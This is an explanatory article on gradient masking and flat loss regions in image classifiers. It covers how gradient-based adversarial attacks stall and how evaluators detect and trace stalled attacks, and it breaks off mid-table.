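# Flat and zero-gradient regions in classifiers: real robustness or a stalled attack

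## What a flat region is and why attacks follow gradients

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they usually measure a model's resistance by attacking it themselves. Most attacks follow a gradient. They compute how the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel, take a step in the most damaging direction, and repeat. On some models the gradient is zero, so the search never leaves its starting point. A model that withstands an attack for this reason is often still unsafe, because the adversarial examples still exist and another kind of search can find them.

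A recent case is similar, although its gradients are small and erratic rather than exactly zero. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of using the ordinary supervised method. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the reward-trained network kept 56% accuracy under a standard gradient attack, against 5% for an ordinary network of the same design. In a further test, the reward-trained network had 49% accuracy on attack examples made on it, but only 8% on examples made on the ordinary network. Its own gradient had not led the attack to these more damaging inputs.

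### Scores, margins and budgets

For an input x, a classifier computes a score zᵢ(x) for each class i and outputs the class with the highest score. If the correct class is y, the margin is

m(x) = z_y(x) − max zᵢ(x), with the maximum taken over all i ≠ y.

The model classifies an input correctly when the margin is positive and misclassifies it when the margin is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the classifier switches from one class to another.

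The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual choices: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A model is robust at x with radius ε if the margin stays positive at every input within ε of x. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Any one attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Carlini and Wagner warn that a weak attack can make the bound useless.

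*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) defines a network's robustness without a fixed budget, as the average size of the smallest successful change relative to the size of the image. Either way, robustness depends on where the boundary lies, and the gradient is not part of the definition. Attackers use the gradient only because they need a practical way to search. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, far too many to try every combination, but a single backward pass through the network gives the slope with respect to each one.

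### Two attacks and a zero gradient

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a maximisation problem. The attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss L as large as possible, where the loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one update:

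xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here α is the step size, the sign function replaces each gradient entry with +1, −1 or 0, and Π projects the result back into the budget. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full size ε, to x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

If α is 0.01 and the gradient for two pixels is (0.2, −0.0004), PGD raises the first pixel by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01. Dividing that gradient by a billion would not change the step, because PGD uses only the signs. But the sign of zero is zero, so at a gradient of (0, 0) the image does not change. The next iteration computes the same gradient at the same point, and running more iterations does not help. The version of PGD for L2 budgets divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. It also turns a tiny gradient into a full step, but has no direction to follow when the gradient is exactly zero.

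Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is close to the best possible first-order adversary, an attack that uses only gradients of the loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence for their claim on networks where the attack increases the loss. On a flat region, the final losses would cluster even more tightly because none of the runs would have moved, so the clustering would not show that the attack is strong.

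An exact zero can also come from rounding. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Carlini and Wagner found that it raised the average sum of the scores' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. Softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities, then gave values so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient, though mathematically nonzero, rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The fast gradient sign method failed on these networks, but the attack that Carlini and Wagner built on the raw scores succeeded on every image they tried.

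That attack minimises the size of the change δ plus a penalty for not yet having fooled the model:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(m(x′), 0)

This is the form for an attacker who will accept any wrong class; the original aims at a chosen class and compares its score with the best of the others. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty, and the attacker searches for the smallest c that works. With plain gradient descent and step size η, one update is

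δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − η · ( 2δₜ + c · ∇f(x + δₜ) )

At the original image, δ is zero, so only the penalty can start the search. If the penalty's gradient is also zero, the search does not move, and increasing c does not help because c times zero is zero. If the search starts from a random nearby point instead, only the distance term acts while the penalty stays flat. Each step then multiplies δ by (1 − 2η), and the search moves back to the original image.

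Unlike a sign-based step, this plain update shrinks with the gradient, so the attack has trouble even before the gradient reaches zero. Carlini and Wagner show that when the distance is not squared, the constant c must exceed the inverse of the penalty's gradient before the attack makes any progress. For one penalty they tried, the gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search was therefore far too large for its later stages. They preferred the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps according to recent gradients, although rescaling cannot provide a direction where the gradient is zero.

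A flat region can also come from the function that the attack minimises. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and one way to ensure this is to clip them inside that function. Carlini and Wagner point out that once a pixel has moved past the limit, the function's derivative with respect to that pixel is zero, so gradient descent cannot bring it back. They avoid this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can take any real value.

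### Plateaus, kinks and masked gradients

A plateau is a region of inputs where the function an attack optimises is constant, so its gradient is exactly zero. A kink is a point where a function is continuous but has no single derivative. For example, the common building block ReLU, which outputs max(0, u), has a kink at u = 0, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. Any number from 0 to 1 can stand in for the derivative there. Such a number is called a subgradient, and software picks one by convention, usually 0 for ReLU. A maximum of several values can also have a kink where two of them tie for largest. Software may therefore return a zero gradient at a kink even though the function rises on one side.

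Gradient masking is a broader condition in which a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help to find them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) introduced the term for defences that leave a model without "useful gradients". The paper's example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its output stays constant until a different training example becomes the closest.

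Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, give an even simpler example. If a model that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" is changed to output only "airplane", the gradient disappears, but the model still labels the same images as cats. An attacker can train a smooth imitation of the model, find adversarial examples on the imitation, and use them against the original.

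Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design causes the masking. Of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their repaired attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

### The slope at a point and the distance to the boundary

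The problem appears even in models with one input. An attacker starts at x = 0 with a budget of 0.1. Model A has a margin of 1 up to x = 0.01 and −1 beyond it. Model B has a margin of 1 up to x = 10 and −1 beyond it. Both have the same margin and zero slope at x = 0, so PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, if started there, don't move, and both models appear robust. Model B is robust within the budget, but a change slightly larger than 0.01 makes model A misclassify the input.

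Compare model C, whose margin is 1 − 100x. Its boundary is also at 0.01, but its slope of −100 leads an attack straight there. When the margin is a straight line, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the steepness, here 1/100. The same calculation on a plateau gives 1/0, an infinite distance, which is wrong for A and for B alike. A slope measured at one point describes infinitesimal changes, and the attacker makes finite ones. (A slope bound, which limits the steepness throughout a region, can give a guaranteed distance.)

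Random starting points would let the attack on model A succeed, since 45% of the points between −0.1 and 0.1 lie above 0.01. With more input dimensions, random starts can stop helping. Suppose a model errs only when each of 100 pixels has risen by more than 0.01. The boundary is still 0.01 away in the L∞ norm, but a random start inside the budget lands past it with probability 0.45¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10³⁵.

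*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports an experiment that shows this contrast. Papernot's team trained one network on adversarial changes of size 0.15 and another on changes of size 0.3, then attacked both with changes of size 0.3. Against the network trained at 0.15, direct attacks succeeded 10% of the time, and examples made using a substitute model succeeded 39% of the time. Against the network trained at 0.3, both attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. Training on the smaller changes had partly hidden the adversarial examples from the direct attack, while training on the larger ones seems to have removed most of those either attack could find.

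### Three things called flat

So far "flat" has described the loss, or the margin, as a function of the input. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) plots the loss around an image and treats a flatter surface as a sign of greater robustness, because a successful attack may then need a larger change. This inference can be sound if it rests on the whole neighbourhood. If the usual cross-entropy loss stayed below ln 2 (about 0.69) at every input within the budget, the correct class would always have more than half the probability and no attack could succeed. But the plots cover only two directions, the gradient and a random one, and on a model with masked gradients the gradient direction may be no more informative than the random one.

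Other researchers use "loss landscape" to mean the loss as a function of the model's weights, with the inputs either held fixed or attacked again each time the weights change. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) distinguishes this "weight loss landscape" from the "input loss landscape". In its experiments, networks with flatter weight landscapes had a smaller gap in robustness between training and test images. However, stopping training early gave the flattest weight landscape of the methods compared but not the highest robustness on test images, because robustness on training images had reached only about 60%.

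Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formal link between weight-space flatness and adversarial robustness, but it holds only locally. They also point out flat regions in which the model is confidently wrong. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) challenges even the local guarantee with a counterexample that breaks the resulting robustness certificate by a factor of more than 210.

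Finally, a decision boundary can be flat in the sense that it fills a whole region where two classes tie. This can happen when a classifier computes its scores from tropical distance, as some image classifiers do. The tropical distance between two vectors is the largest minus the smallest coordinate of their difference. For example, the input (5, −5, 0) is at tropical distance 10 from both of the centres (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A small change to the input alters both distances by the same amount, so the tie persists and the difference between them has zero gradient. With Euclidean distance, the points equidistant from two different centres form only a thin sheet.

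*Tropical bisectors and Voronoi diagrams* (Criado, Joswig and Santos, 2019) gives the exact condition. For tropical distance, such a region exists when the difference between the two centres has two equal coordinates. In the example, the first two coordinates of the difference are both zero. An arbitrarily small shift of one centre can make them unequal, so these regions should be rare when the centres' coordinates are unrelated. Within such a region, the software's tie-breaking rule decides the class.

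### Three things called harder

Claims that a defence makes a model "harder" to break need care, because the defence may only force the attacker to use more computation or another method, without moving the decision boundary. The reward-trained network of Zou and colleagues fits that description. Under Square Attack, a gradient-free attack that uses only the model's outputs, it scored 12.0% and the ordinary network scored 11.6%. When the same team added adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, the reward-trained network scored 32% under Square Attack and its ordinary counterpart scored 20%. This larger gap is better evidence that the boundary has moved, because Square Attack doesn't rely on gradients.

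A flat region also makes robustness harder to measure, because a stalled attack leaves the upper bound on robustness far too high. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that an evaluator in the classical setting only has to ensure that the input gradient is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial examples. They also judge that robustness to small bounded changes is still largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defences lack rigour.

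A flat region can also make a robust model harder to train. Adversarial training usually finds its altered inputs by following the gradient. In a flat region, an attack that starts from the original image returns it unchanged, so the model learns nothing about the nearby decision boundary.

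## Checking whether an attack has stalled

A model keeps its accuracy both when an attack never moves and when an attack searches well but finds nothing. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by comparing different attacks on the same model, examining the record of a single attack, or searching without gradients.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients, because a gradient attack that works properly should not produce them.

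One sign of a stalled attack is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one such as PGD. PGD can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck at a local optimum. Gomes, who compared the attacks on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, is also suspicious when PGD succeeds much more often than the single-step attack, since this suggests that the gradient at the original image pointed the wrong way. A network trained on single-step attacks had 77% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and 0% under PGD. But an undefended network also fell from 43% to 0%, so this gap is weak evidence on its own.

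Another sign that an attack has stalled is that a white-box attack, which has full access to the model, does worse than a black-box attack, which has no access to its gradients. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack should do at least as well.

An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. It could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, which any useful classifier will label differently. If the classifier still labels some images correctly, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that certainly exist. In Gomes's tests, unlimited PGD reduced accuracy to 4% on a network trained with Adversarial Interpolation and to 0% on all the others.

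Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. If any of these points is adversarial and the gradient attack found none, the gradients were not useful for guiding the attack.

Finally, a larger budget should help the attacker, because it allows every change that a smaller budget allows and many more. When Gomes raised the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 29.5% to 8% on a network trained with PGD, but only from 73.5% to 70% on the Adversarial Interpolation network.

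Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not catch every case, and some of the signs do not appear on an exact plateau. There, the fast gradient sign method and PGD both return the original image unchanged if they start from it, so comparing them is uninformative. Random sampling also fails if the misclassified inputs fill only a tiny part of the region the budget allows. The budget tests are more useful here because an attack that cannot move leaves accuracy the same at every budget, including an unlimited one.

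### The 2018 audit

Athalye and colleagues developed these signs while examining the nine defences mentioned earlier, all accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. They chose defences that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Three of these used an operation that had no usable derivative or caused numerical errors, two used randomness, and two passed the image through such a long computation that the gradients could vanish or explode.

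In the original tests of thermometer encoding, a black-box attack lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, a warning that the white-box attack might have stalled. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the designers' white-box attack but only 67% under their black-box attack, which used examples made on another network. Athalye's team later used a smooth approximation of the encoding in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in the same audit, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

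Defense-GAN, the one defence that the repaired attacks broke only partly, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the audit could not reduce the robustness claimed for either. We cannot infer from nine papers at one conference how often defences fail today, but they show that specialists could be badly wrong even after testing their own work against strong attacks.

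### The record of a single attack

Comparing attacks reveals that something is wrong, but not always what it is. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six automatic checks, most of which examine the gradients, losses and intermediate images of one attack. The table lists them with the thresholds used in the paper's experiments. The last column adds the result each check would give if an attack started on a wide plateau and never left it.

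| Indicator | What triggers it | On a wide plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Triggered |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Not triggered |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that the model classifies correctly | Not triggered |
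| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Not triggered, since nothing improves |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Depends on the stand-in |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with an unlimited budget fails | Triggered |

The incomplete-optimisation check can mislead an evaluator who uses it alone. It detects attacks that are still improving when they stop, but a stalled attack has a flat loss curve, just like one that has finished optimising.

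Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong. One was a defensively distilled network, whose gradients round to zero. It triggered the checks for unavailable gradients and unconstrained failure, but not the one for incomplete optimisation. Its accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1% once the attack used the raw scores. An improved version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes had left accuracy at 99% with the usual cross-entropy loss, because the better optimiser still had no gradient to follow.

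Other evaluations had failed for simpler reasons. One defence, which tries to detect adversarial inputs, had very small but nonzero gradients, and its original evaluation used a version of PGD that did not rescale them. Restoring the rescaling and doubling the iterations to 100 cut accuracy from 77% to 1%. The accuracy of an ensemble of networks fell from 48% to 0% when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10. The team also found that four popular attack libraries returned the last image PGD reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. This error affected 23% of the images in the original evaluation of one classifier with a very noisy loss.

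As a control, the team used PGD to attack an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. The attacks reduced their accuracy to 0% and 48%, respectively, and triggered no indicators.

A triggered indicator may point to a weak attack without showing that the model's robustness is false. Pintor's team tested six published robust models, and the unlimited attack failed on some images for every model. On a network that Carmon and colleagues had trained with extra unlabelled images, it failed on three or four images out of ten, depending on the loss. Gomes's unlimited PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 0%, so those failures seem to reflect the particular attack Pintor's team used. They are still a good reason to try another attack, which is how Pintor's team interpret them.

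Gomes tested five measures of how strongly a network masks its gradients, and two worked best. One is the cosine of the angle between the change made by a single-step attack and the change made by a ten-step PGD attack, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The other is the same quantity for the changes at consecutive PGD iterations, which shows how often the attack changes direction. A network trained with PGD scored 0.72 and 0.59 on the two measures, and one trained on large single-step attacks scored 0.07 and 0.08. The undefended network also scored low, at 0.06 and 0.04, so a low score suggests masking only in a model that also appears robust. Gomes adds that the scores depend on the network's architecture and need to be compared with those of a robust model of the same design.

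These measures suit sharply curved loss surfaces better than flat ones. On a plateau, both attacks may return a change of zero, which has no direction, so the cosine is undefined. Gomes also tried the length of the gradient and the error of a straight-line approximation to the model's scores. In the experiments, low values of both coincided with unmasked gradients. But both are exactly zero inside a plateau, which would look like the best possible result.

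### Estimating a slope from outputs alone

One common gradient-free attack, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), estimates the gradient from pairs of nearby points. At each step, the attack

1. draws a random vector Δ whose entries are all +1 or −1;
2. computes the loss at x + αΔ and at x − αΔ, where α is a small sampling step;
3. divides the difference between the two losses by 2α and multiplies the result by Δ;
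4. averages this estimate over many random vectors and uses the average in place of the gradient in PGD.

In symbols, one estimate is

ĝ = [ L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ) ] / (2α) · Δ

Suppose the loss is a plane with slope (3, 1). With Δ = (1, 1), the estimate is (4, 4), and with Δ = (1, −1), it is (2, −2). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true slope, (3, 1). The error in each coordinate comes from the slopes in the other coordinates and cancels over many draws of Δ, so images with hundreds or thousands of pixels need many samples.

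SPSA can help where software returns a wrong or missing derivative, or where the loss has fine ripples that more widely spaced sample points can step across. It does not help on a plateau wider than its sampling step, because the two sampled losses are equal and every estimate is zero, however many are averaged. Model A from the previous section has a margin of 1 up to x = 0.01 and −1 beyond it. From x = 0 with α = 0.001, SPSA compares 1 with 1 and finds no slope. With α = 0.02, it compares −1 with 1 and estimates a slope of −2/0.04 = −50 for the margin, which points towards the boundary. The point at x = 0.02 is already misclassified, so the attack should also check whether any point it samples is misclassified.

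The sampling step therefore matters as much as the number of samples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used a sampling step α between 0.0001 and 0.001. Brightness levels in an ordinary digital image are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so the largest of these steps changes each pixel by only about a quarter of a level. If a model rounded its input to whole levels, SPSA with these steps would usually measure no change in the model's output.

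Yadav's team averaged 16 random vectors at each step for most models. Each vector requires two evaluations of the model, so a step takes 32. Gomes used 256 vectors and 15 iterations, or 7,680 evaluations per image. A 100-step PGD attack needs only 100 forward and backward passes.

### Random search with squares

Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. For an L∞ budget of ε, it starts by adding vertical stripes to the image that raise or lower each colour channel by ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square region, sets each colour channel within it to its original values plus or minus ε, and queries the model. It keeps the new square only if the margin falls. The squares get smaller as the search proceeds. AutoAttack, a widely used suite that combines Square Attack with three gradient attacks, allows Square Attack 5,000 queries per image by default.

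Square Attack changes pixels by the full budget, so it can cross a plateau that SPSA's small step would never leave. But it still can't distinguish good squares from bad ones unless the margin changes. In the earlier example of a model that errs only when each of 100 pixels has risen by more than 0.01, raising 50 of them leaves the margin unchanged, so the attack discards this partial progress.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, automatically marks an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack, a black-box attack, leaves a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues object that this check can miss flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation. Square Attack's success is therefore much stronger evidence that an evaluation is flawed than its failure is that the evaluation is sound.

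### Searching back from a misclassified input

Decision-based attacks need only the predicted class. They start from an input that the model classifies differently from the original, such as an image of another class, and move it towards the original while keeping the two predictions different. The search starts on the other side of the decision boundary, so it doesn't have to escape a plateau around the original image.

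The simplest version is bisection along the straight line between the original image and the misclassified one. The attacker queries the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries reduce an interval of length 1 to 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

On model A, with x = 1 as the misclassified end, the first six midpoints run from 0.5 down to 0.0156, and the model misclassifies all of them. It classifies the seventh, 0.0078, correctly, so the next midpoint is larger. After ten queries the boundary lies between 0.0098 and 0.0107. The margin was flat at every midpoint, but this didn't affect the search because bisection uses only the label at each point.

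Bisection finds a boundary point on one line, but in an image with thousands of pixels, another direction may lead to a much closer boundary point. The Boundary Attack continues from the point found by bisection with a random walk along the boundary, keeping the image misclassified while reducing its distance from the original.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, checked for stalled attacks on networks trained to protect the privacy of their training data. This training limits the influence of each example and adds random noise to the weight updates. Under some settings, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten iterations and never reached 100%. This plateau was not reliable evidence that privacy training had made the networks more robust, because the Boundary Attack, with an L2 budget of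 1, succeeded on 98.3% of images for one of these networks and on 19.1% for an ordinary network of the same design. Boenisch and colleagues also built three networks with especially strong gradient masking, in which most gradients were exactly zero and the rest were extremely large.

The Boundary Attack ran for 25,000 iterations per image, and each iteration needed at least one query. Athalye and colleagues do not count the time an attack takes as protection, so by their standard a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than an otherwise equally robust model that takes one second.

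Some methods that use bisection still rely on the gradient. Yadav's team estimated each image's distance from the boundary by running AutoAttack's methods at a series of budgets chosen by bisection. If the attack stalls during such a search, the search will overestimate the distance.

### A defence with a spiky loss surface

The checks also apply when the gradient is large but useless. The 2024 paper "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" describes a defence that gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and reads class scores from several layers. A rule called CrossMax adjusts these scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers. The paper reported high accuracy under AutoAttack. It also showed that an unlimited attack aimed at the class "cat" produced an image with cat-like features, which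 suggested that the gradients were informative.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first plotted the loss around an image in two directions, one of them towards a known adversarial example. The surface was covered in sharp spikes. Most of them disappeared when every query used the same random noise, although a marked local minimum remained. Averaging over many random draws also smoothed the surface. A test for unstable predictions is designed to detect this problem, which a test for zero gradients would not have detected.

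They then ran a unit test that Zimmermann and colleagues devised for attacks. The tester trains a new last layer for the network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that fails on this altered network is too weak. The attack from the original evaluation passed on only 60% of inputs. The test's advantage over most of the others is that it measures the attack on a problem with a known solution.

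Zhang and colleagues improved the attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255. It includes results on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
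| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using the more effective of this attack and a second one on each image lowered the results slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while generating the adversarial examples, which were then tested on the complete defence. CrossMax had been keeping the attack from finding examples that worked against it.

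In the first version of the attackers' report, a bug let the attack change images by up to ten times the permitted amount. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. For the corrected results, the attackers saved the adversarial images and used a separate program to test them against the original defence. Evaluators should do the same, because an attack that exceeds the permitted amount makes a robust model look weak.

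### One masked model among the kernel machines

Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines were often more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks. A kernel machine classifies an input by measuring its similarity to each training example with a function called a kernel, then adding up the results with learned weights. The study mainly used Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. Comparing an input with every training example is slow, so a random feature classifier approximates the sum with a fixed number of randomly chosen functions. The robustness result would mean little if the kernel machines' gradients were masked, so the team compared PGD with SPSA.

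PGD was the stronger attack against most models. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, one Laplacian kernel machine kept 66.3% accuracy under PGD and 78.6% under SPSA at a budget of 8/255. SPSA was stronger against the random feature classifiers based on the Laplacian kernel. The table compares one of these classifiers, tested on handwritten Japanese characters, with a Gaussian random feature classifier tested on Fashion-MNIST.

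| Budget | Laplacian, PGD | Laplacian, SPSA | Gaussian, PGD | Gaussian, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% | 42.9% | 49.2% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% | 16.0% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At 8/255, PGD overstated the Laplacian classifier's accuracy by at least 54 percentage points. The accuracy measured with PGD also fell slowly as the budget grew, which was another warning sign. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the random functions in the approximation. For the Laplacian kernel, the frequencies of these functions come from a distribution that often produces extreme values, so the classifier's output can rise and fall very rapidly as the input changes. The gradient then reflects only a tiny local fluctuation, while SPSA compares points far enough apart to detect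 the broader trend.

The evidence that the other models are free of masking is not as strong. The team treated SPSA's weaker results as confirmation, but noisy estimates can also make SPSA weak. These images have 784 pixels, and for most models each estimate averaged only 16 random directions. Although a successful SPSA attack proves that PGD missed adversarial examples, SPSA may fail only because it needs more samples or a larger step.

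### When a model passes every check

Passing these checks shows only that the evaluation avoided some known mistakes. The model may still not be robust, and its gradients may still be masked. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find bugs but cannot show that a program has none. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must show that every attack method fails, because an attacker needs only one that works.

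Gomes's results include a network trained with a method called Feature Scatter that nearly passed these checks. PGD did better than the single-step attack, leaving 67.5% accuracy compared with 71.5%, and unlimited PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. SPSA left 67%, almost the same as PGD. The only hint of a stalled attack was that doubling the budget lowered accuracy under PGD by just six points. AutoAttack then reduced accuracy at the original budget to 39%.

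AutoAttack's result is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy. AutoAttack left the ensemble defence with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 50 points more than the attack Zhang's team designed for that model did.

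## Finding the part of the computation that is flat

An evaluator who knows that an attack has stalled still has to find out why. The zero gradient may come from the loss, a layer of the network, a step that prepares the image, or a distance term in the attack itself. The search is fairly mechanical because software computes gradients by starting at the loss and working back towards the pixels, multiplying by the derivatives of each component in turn. Once the product reaches zero, it stays zero all the way to the pixels.

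### Tracing the zero backwards

The evaluator can follow the same route:

1. Take test images that the model classifies correctly and compute the input gradient of the exact function the attack optimises. Record the share of images for which every entry is exactly zero, separately for each class.
2. For the images with a zero gradient, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores. If it is already zero, the loss is flat at those scores.
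3. Otherwise, compute the gradient with respect to the values entering the last layer, then the values entering each earlier activation function, moving towards the input.
4. Compare the gradient just after any input processing, such as clipping, rounding or compression, with the gradient at the original pixels.
5. After replacing the flat part, start again.

The flat part is the component with a nonzero gradient at its output and a zero gradient at its input. For example, if the gradient is nonzero at the output of a step that rounds the pixels but zero at the pixels, the rounding step is the flat part.

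The last step matters because one zero gradient hides any other flat parts nearer the input. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG, then classifies it with a network that has an altered sigmoid layer. Their attack succeeded only after they approximated the derivatives of both components. The compression had no derivative, and in such cases software may report an error instead of a zero. Their check for unavailable gradients examines ten images and raises a warning if any of them is affected. That is enough to stop a pointless attack, but estimating the share of affected images takes a larger sample.

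*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the classes need separate counts. The researchers trained models to decide whether a voter had marked a bubble on a ballot paper, and added no defence against attacks. They then ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles for each model. The table shows how many had an exactly zero gradient at the first step.

| Model | Training images | Marked, of 500 | Blank, of 500 |
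|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Clear marks | 0 | 0 |
| Small convolutional network | Clear marks | 500 | 0 |
| 20-layer residual network | Clear marks | 500 | 500 |
| Linear classifier | Clear and ambiguous marks | 0 | 0 |
| Small convolutional network | Clear and ambiguous marks | 498 | 0 |
| 20-layer residual network | Clear and ambiguous marks | 23 | 156 |

For the small network trained on clear marks, the overall share is 50%, but the result depends entirely on the class. PGD could not take a first step from any marked bubble, while every blank one had a nonzero gradient.

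### How the loss becomes flat

Mahmood's team traced these zeros to the final softmax and the cross-entropy loss. Softmax computes each probability as pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to each score gives

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every other class i.

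The gradient is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). An attack that follows it lowers the first score and raises the other two. As the model becomes more confident in the correct class, all three entries shrink toward zero, but in exact arithmetic they never reach it.

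Computers store these numbers with limited precision. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by g. Its probability is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and the wrong class has probability e⁻ᵍ/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, so 1 + e⁻ᵍ rounds to 1 once e⁻ᵍ is no more than half that spacing. When g is at least 24 ln 2, or about 16.6, the computed p_y is therefore exactly 1 and the correct-class entry, p_y − 1, is exactly 0.

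The wrong-class entry stays nonzero up to a much larger gap, because 32-bit numbers are spaced far more closely near zero than near 1. The smallest positive number stored at full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, and e⁻ᵍ falls below it at a gap of 87.3. Some software and hardware then return zero. Others use less precise "subnormal" numbers down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which corresponds to a gap of 103.3. The result then rounds to zero at a gap of about 104. The same calculation gives the thresholds for other standard formats.

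| Format | Correct-class entry becomes zero | Wrong-class entry becomes zero, without subnormals | Wrong-class entry becomes zero, with subnormals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 9.7 | 17.3 |
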